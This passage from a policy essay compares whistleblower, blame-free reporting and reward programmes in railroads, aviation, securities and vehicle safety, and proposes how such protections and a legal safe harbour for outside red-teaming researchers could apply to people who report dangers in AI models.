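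The "good faith" standard also requires less of a whistleblower than most whistleblower laws do. In *Monohon v. BNSF Railway* (2021), a track inspector told a supervisor that wearing a seat belt while inspecting track from a moving vehicle was unsafe. A federal appeals court held that the inspector only needed to honestly believe it was unsafe. An AI evaluator alarmed by a single strange result would have a claim under that test, but might not under SB 53.

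That leniency is easier to defend on a railroad, where the danger is usually a particular piece of track or equipment that someone can inspect. Almost any capable AI model is hazardous in somebody's honest opinion, so an AI law could reasonably borrow the phrase "hazardous safety or security condition" but keep the reasonable-belief test.

The statute also protects an inspector who refuses to authorise the use of equipment she believes is dangerous. The protection applies only if she has no reasonable alternative and a reasonable person would see an imminent danger of death or serious injury. An equivalent for AI would let an evaluator refuse to sign off on a release. She would often fail the imminence condition, because a model's harm depends on what its users do weeks or months later.

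| | Aviation (AIR21) | Nuclear (section 211) | Railroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Contractors' staff | Covered | Covered | Covered for reports of violations; the clause on danger names only railroads |
| Deadline to complain | 90 days | 180 days | 180 days |
| Move to federal court if the department is late | No | After one year | After 210 days |

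### Reporting without blame

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects accounts of mistakes and near misses. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had made almost the same mistake six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences. NASA describes itself as an independent third party between the regulator and the industry. Its analysts read each report, remove names and other identifying details, and warn the FAA and the industry about hazards.

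In return, the FAA waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must be the person's first in five years. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, people file more than 10,000 reports a month and have filed over 2.3 million in total. Because reporting is voluntary, these counts don't measure how often each problem occurs.

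AI developers could use a similar confidential body. If staff anywhere had noticed a near miss before the Hugging Face incident, the body could have warned every developer without naming the source. It could also connect reports from people who don't know about each other. Wilson and colleagues write that ten more Boeing employees spoke publicly after the death of another whistleblower, Joshua Dean, and that each had seen separate hazards but could not put together the whole story.

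The FAA's waiver addresses pilots' fear of the regulator, but an AI evaluator mainly fears her employer. Filing a report with NASA doesn't stop an airline from dismissing the pilot, and a similar reporting system for AI would not by itself override an NDA. Congress would have to add immunity from contract and trade-secret claims.

Anonymity would also be harder to protect. Any of a very large number of pilots might have filed a given report, whereas perhaps a dozen people have seen the test results for an unreleased AI model. The system would work better for technical near misses, which many employees could have noticed, than for accusations that executives misled the public.

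### What a report needs from a regulator

Barnett could complain about slivers because federal rules governed how Boeing built the 787, and the FAA could send inspectors. Without such rules for AI models, the evaluator's report might reach an official who believed it but had no authority to act.

The aviation and nuclear models fit more easily in Europe, where the AI Office can already enforce duties on developers, than in the United States. Bills before Congress would change this by creating an AI regulator.

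A legislature would still be making a mistake if it waited for a regulator before protecting reports of danger, because officials decide what to regulate partly from what insiders tell them. Even without regulations, a protected report can lead to a hearing, a warning to power grid operators, or a phone call that persuades a company to delay a release.

### How rewards work

Since 2011 the SEC has paid people for original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Awards are between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. They come from a fund financed entirely by sanctions paid by people and companies that broke securities law, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

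The SEC's annual whistleblower award totals vary widely. It awarded about $600 million in the 2023 financial year, including a record award of $279 million. National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) reports awards of about $60 million to 48 people for 2025 and more than $158 million to 65 people for 2026. That brings the total since the programme began to more than $2.4 billion.

SEC whistleblower awards vary so much that the average is misleading. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, found that three people had received nearly 90 per cent of the $88 million awarded by early August, while fourteen had received less than $500,000 each. The paper's title is out of date because the year's average had risen to about $2.4 million by the end of September, roughly twice the 2025 average. But the SEC obtained orders for only $1.095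 billion in 2026, the lowest figure since at least 2018, so less money may be available for future awards.

Congress created a similar programme for vehicle safety in 2015. It is open to employees and contractors of manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, accepts reports of potential defects as well as breaches of its standards, but an award still depends on a violation, such as a manufacturer's failure to recall defective cars in time.

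The agency made its first award in 2021, to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported engine defects. According to Whistleblower Partners, the law firm that represented him, he received $24 million after penalties of up to $210 million against Hyundai and Kia. His award was the maximum 30 per cent, calculated only on the roughly $81 million in cash that the companies initially had to pay. The rest of the penalties was deferred or spent on safety work.

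No later vehicle-safety award appears to be public. NHTSA did not finish its whistleblower rules until December 2024, and they still allow it to refuse to pay a whistleblower who qualifies, according to Whistleblower Network News' *After 8 Year Delay, NHTSA Publishes Final Rules*.

### Do rewards bring better reports?

The best-known study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), traced who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. The employee share is far below the 40 per cent that Ganz and Koch cite for whistleblowers, so anyone quoting either figure should say which frauds it covers.

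Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent of those in other industries. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, the False Claims Act lets an insider sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Money is the obvious explanation for the difference, though the sample contained few healthcare cases and the industry is unusual in other ways. Of the employees identified by name, 82 per cent said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

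Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used lawsuits that employees had filed under the False Claims Act to test whether rewards attract worthless claims, as critics expect. When the financial incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, and the Justice Department investigated for longer and joined and settled a larger share of the cases. Those shares should have fallen if most of the extra lawsuits had been worthless.

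In a laboratory experiment, Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2020) let participants report a manager who broke the rules at other people's expense. Rewards made them more likely to report and did not noticeably weaken their other motives. But in survey experiments with more than 2,000 people, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) found that a small reward could be less effective than a simple duty to report when respondents thought the misconduct was deeply wrong. This was apparently because the reward made them see reporting as a poorly paid transaction rather than a moral choice.

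Sorting tips can be a burden. The SEC reports receiving about 27,000 in the 2025 financial year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. This is a nuisance, but it doesn't justify abandoning rewards, and the SEC can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous award claims.

### Should anyone pay for AI safety reports?

One argument for paying the evaluator is that back pay will not make up for her loss if her report ends her career at the few companies that do this work. A possible award would also make it easier for her to find a lawyer, and research on fraud suggests that money brings out information that insiders would otherwise keep to themselves.

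All that evidence concerns conduct that was already illegal, and it applies best to the company's false account of the tests. If investors relied on that account, the existing SEC programme could pay her.

Reward programmes are less suited to warnings about the danger itself. An award depends on a fine, which usually comes years after a violation, while the most valuable AI warning comes early enough to prevent harm. If the evaluator persuaded the company to fix the model before release, there would be no fine and no award. A reward programme could also give her a reason to wait until the company had published something false. The SEC discourages this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025, but a financial regulator might not consider a two-week delay unreasonable.

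Her job may be another obstacle. The SEC normally refuses awards to compliance staff and internal auditors because their companies already pay them to find wrongdoing. They can qualify if reporting was necessary to prevent substantial harm to investors, or if 120 days have passed since they told the company. An AI programme that copied this rule should also make an exception for danger to the public, because otherwise it would exclude the people who know most.

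SB 53 caps its main penalty at $1 million per violation. The SEC pays whistleblower awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so under similar rules a single maximum fine would produce no award. Even without the threshold, the maximum award of 30 per cent would be $300,000, less than a typical Anthropic engineer earns in a year. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, which would allow much larger awards. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $100 million and the award could be between $10 million and $30 million.

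Rewards make more sense where rules and large fines already exist. The government can already punish illegal exports of advanced AI chips, and in 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill to pay people who report them. For dangers that involve no lawbreaking, protection from dismissal and a quick temporary order would probably do more than a small chance of a large reward. A legislature could pay fixed awards from general funds rather than fines, but an official would then have to decide how much an averted disaster was worth.

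### A safe harbour for outside researchers

These models offer little protection to an academic who finds the same cyberattack capability through an ordinary account, because the threat to her comes from the developer, not an employer.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers make a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research that follows their rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical commitment not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

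The technical commitment is harder to carry out. A researcher testing whether a model will help with an attack types much the same prompts as a criminal seeking that help, and an automated filter can't distinguish their motives. The paper suggests letting trusted bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, and giving anyone whose account a company suspends an independent appeal. Outside vetting would also stop a company from admitting only the researchers it likes, though people without an institution could find it hard to get access.

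A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, just as it can withdraw its reporting policy. Current law offers some firmer protection, but it is incomplete. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking statute, but the policy doesn't stop companies from bringing civil claims. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs of AI models, partly because it thought the obstacle was companies' terms of service, not copyright law.

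Congress could fill the gap by barring civil claims against a researcher who tests in good faith, takes no one's personal data, tells the developer before going public and withholds the working attack. The developer would want the researcher to stay silent for a long time while it repairs the flaw. That is often reasonable for a software fault, which a patch can remove, but there may be no patch for a dangerous ability that is part of the model. A fixed deadline for ending the silence, with a right to warn an authority immediately, would protect the public better than letting the developer decide when the repair is finished.

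The same flaw often affects several companies' models, because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's. Longpre and a larger group proposed in 2025 that a central body should receive reports of such flaws and pass them to every affected developer. This body would serve outside researchers roughly as NASA serves pilots, provided the law also protected the researchers from the companies that received their reports.
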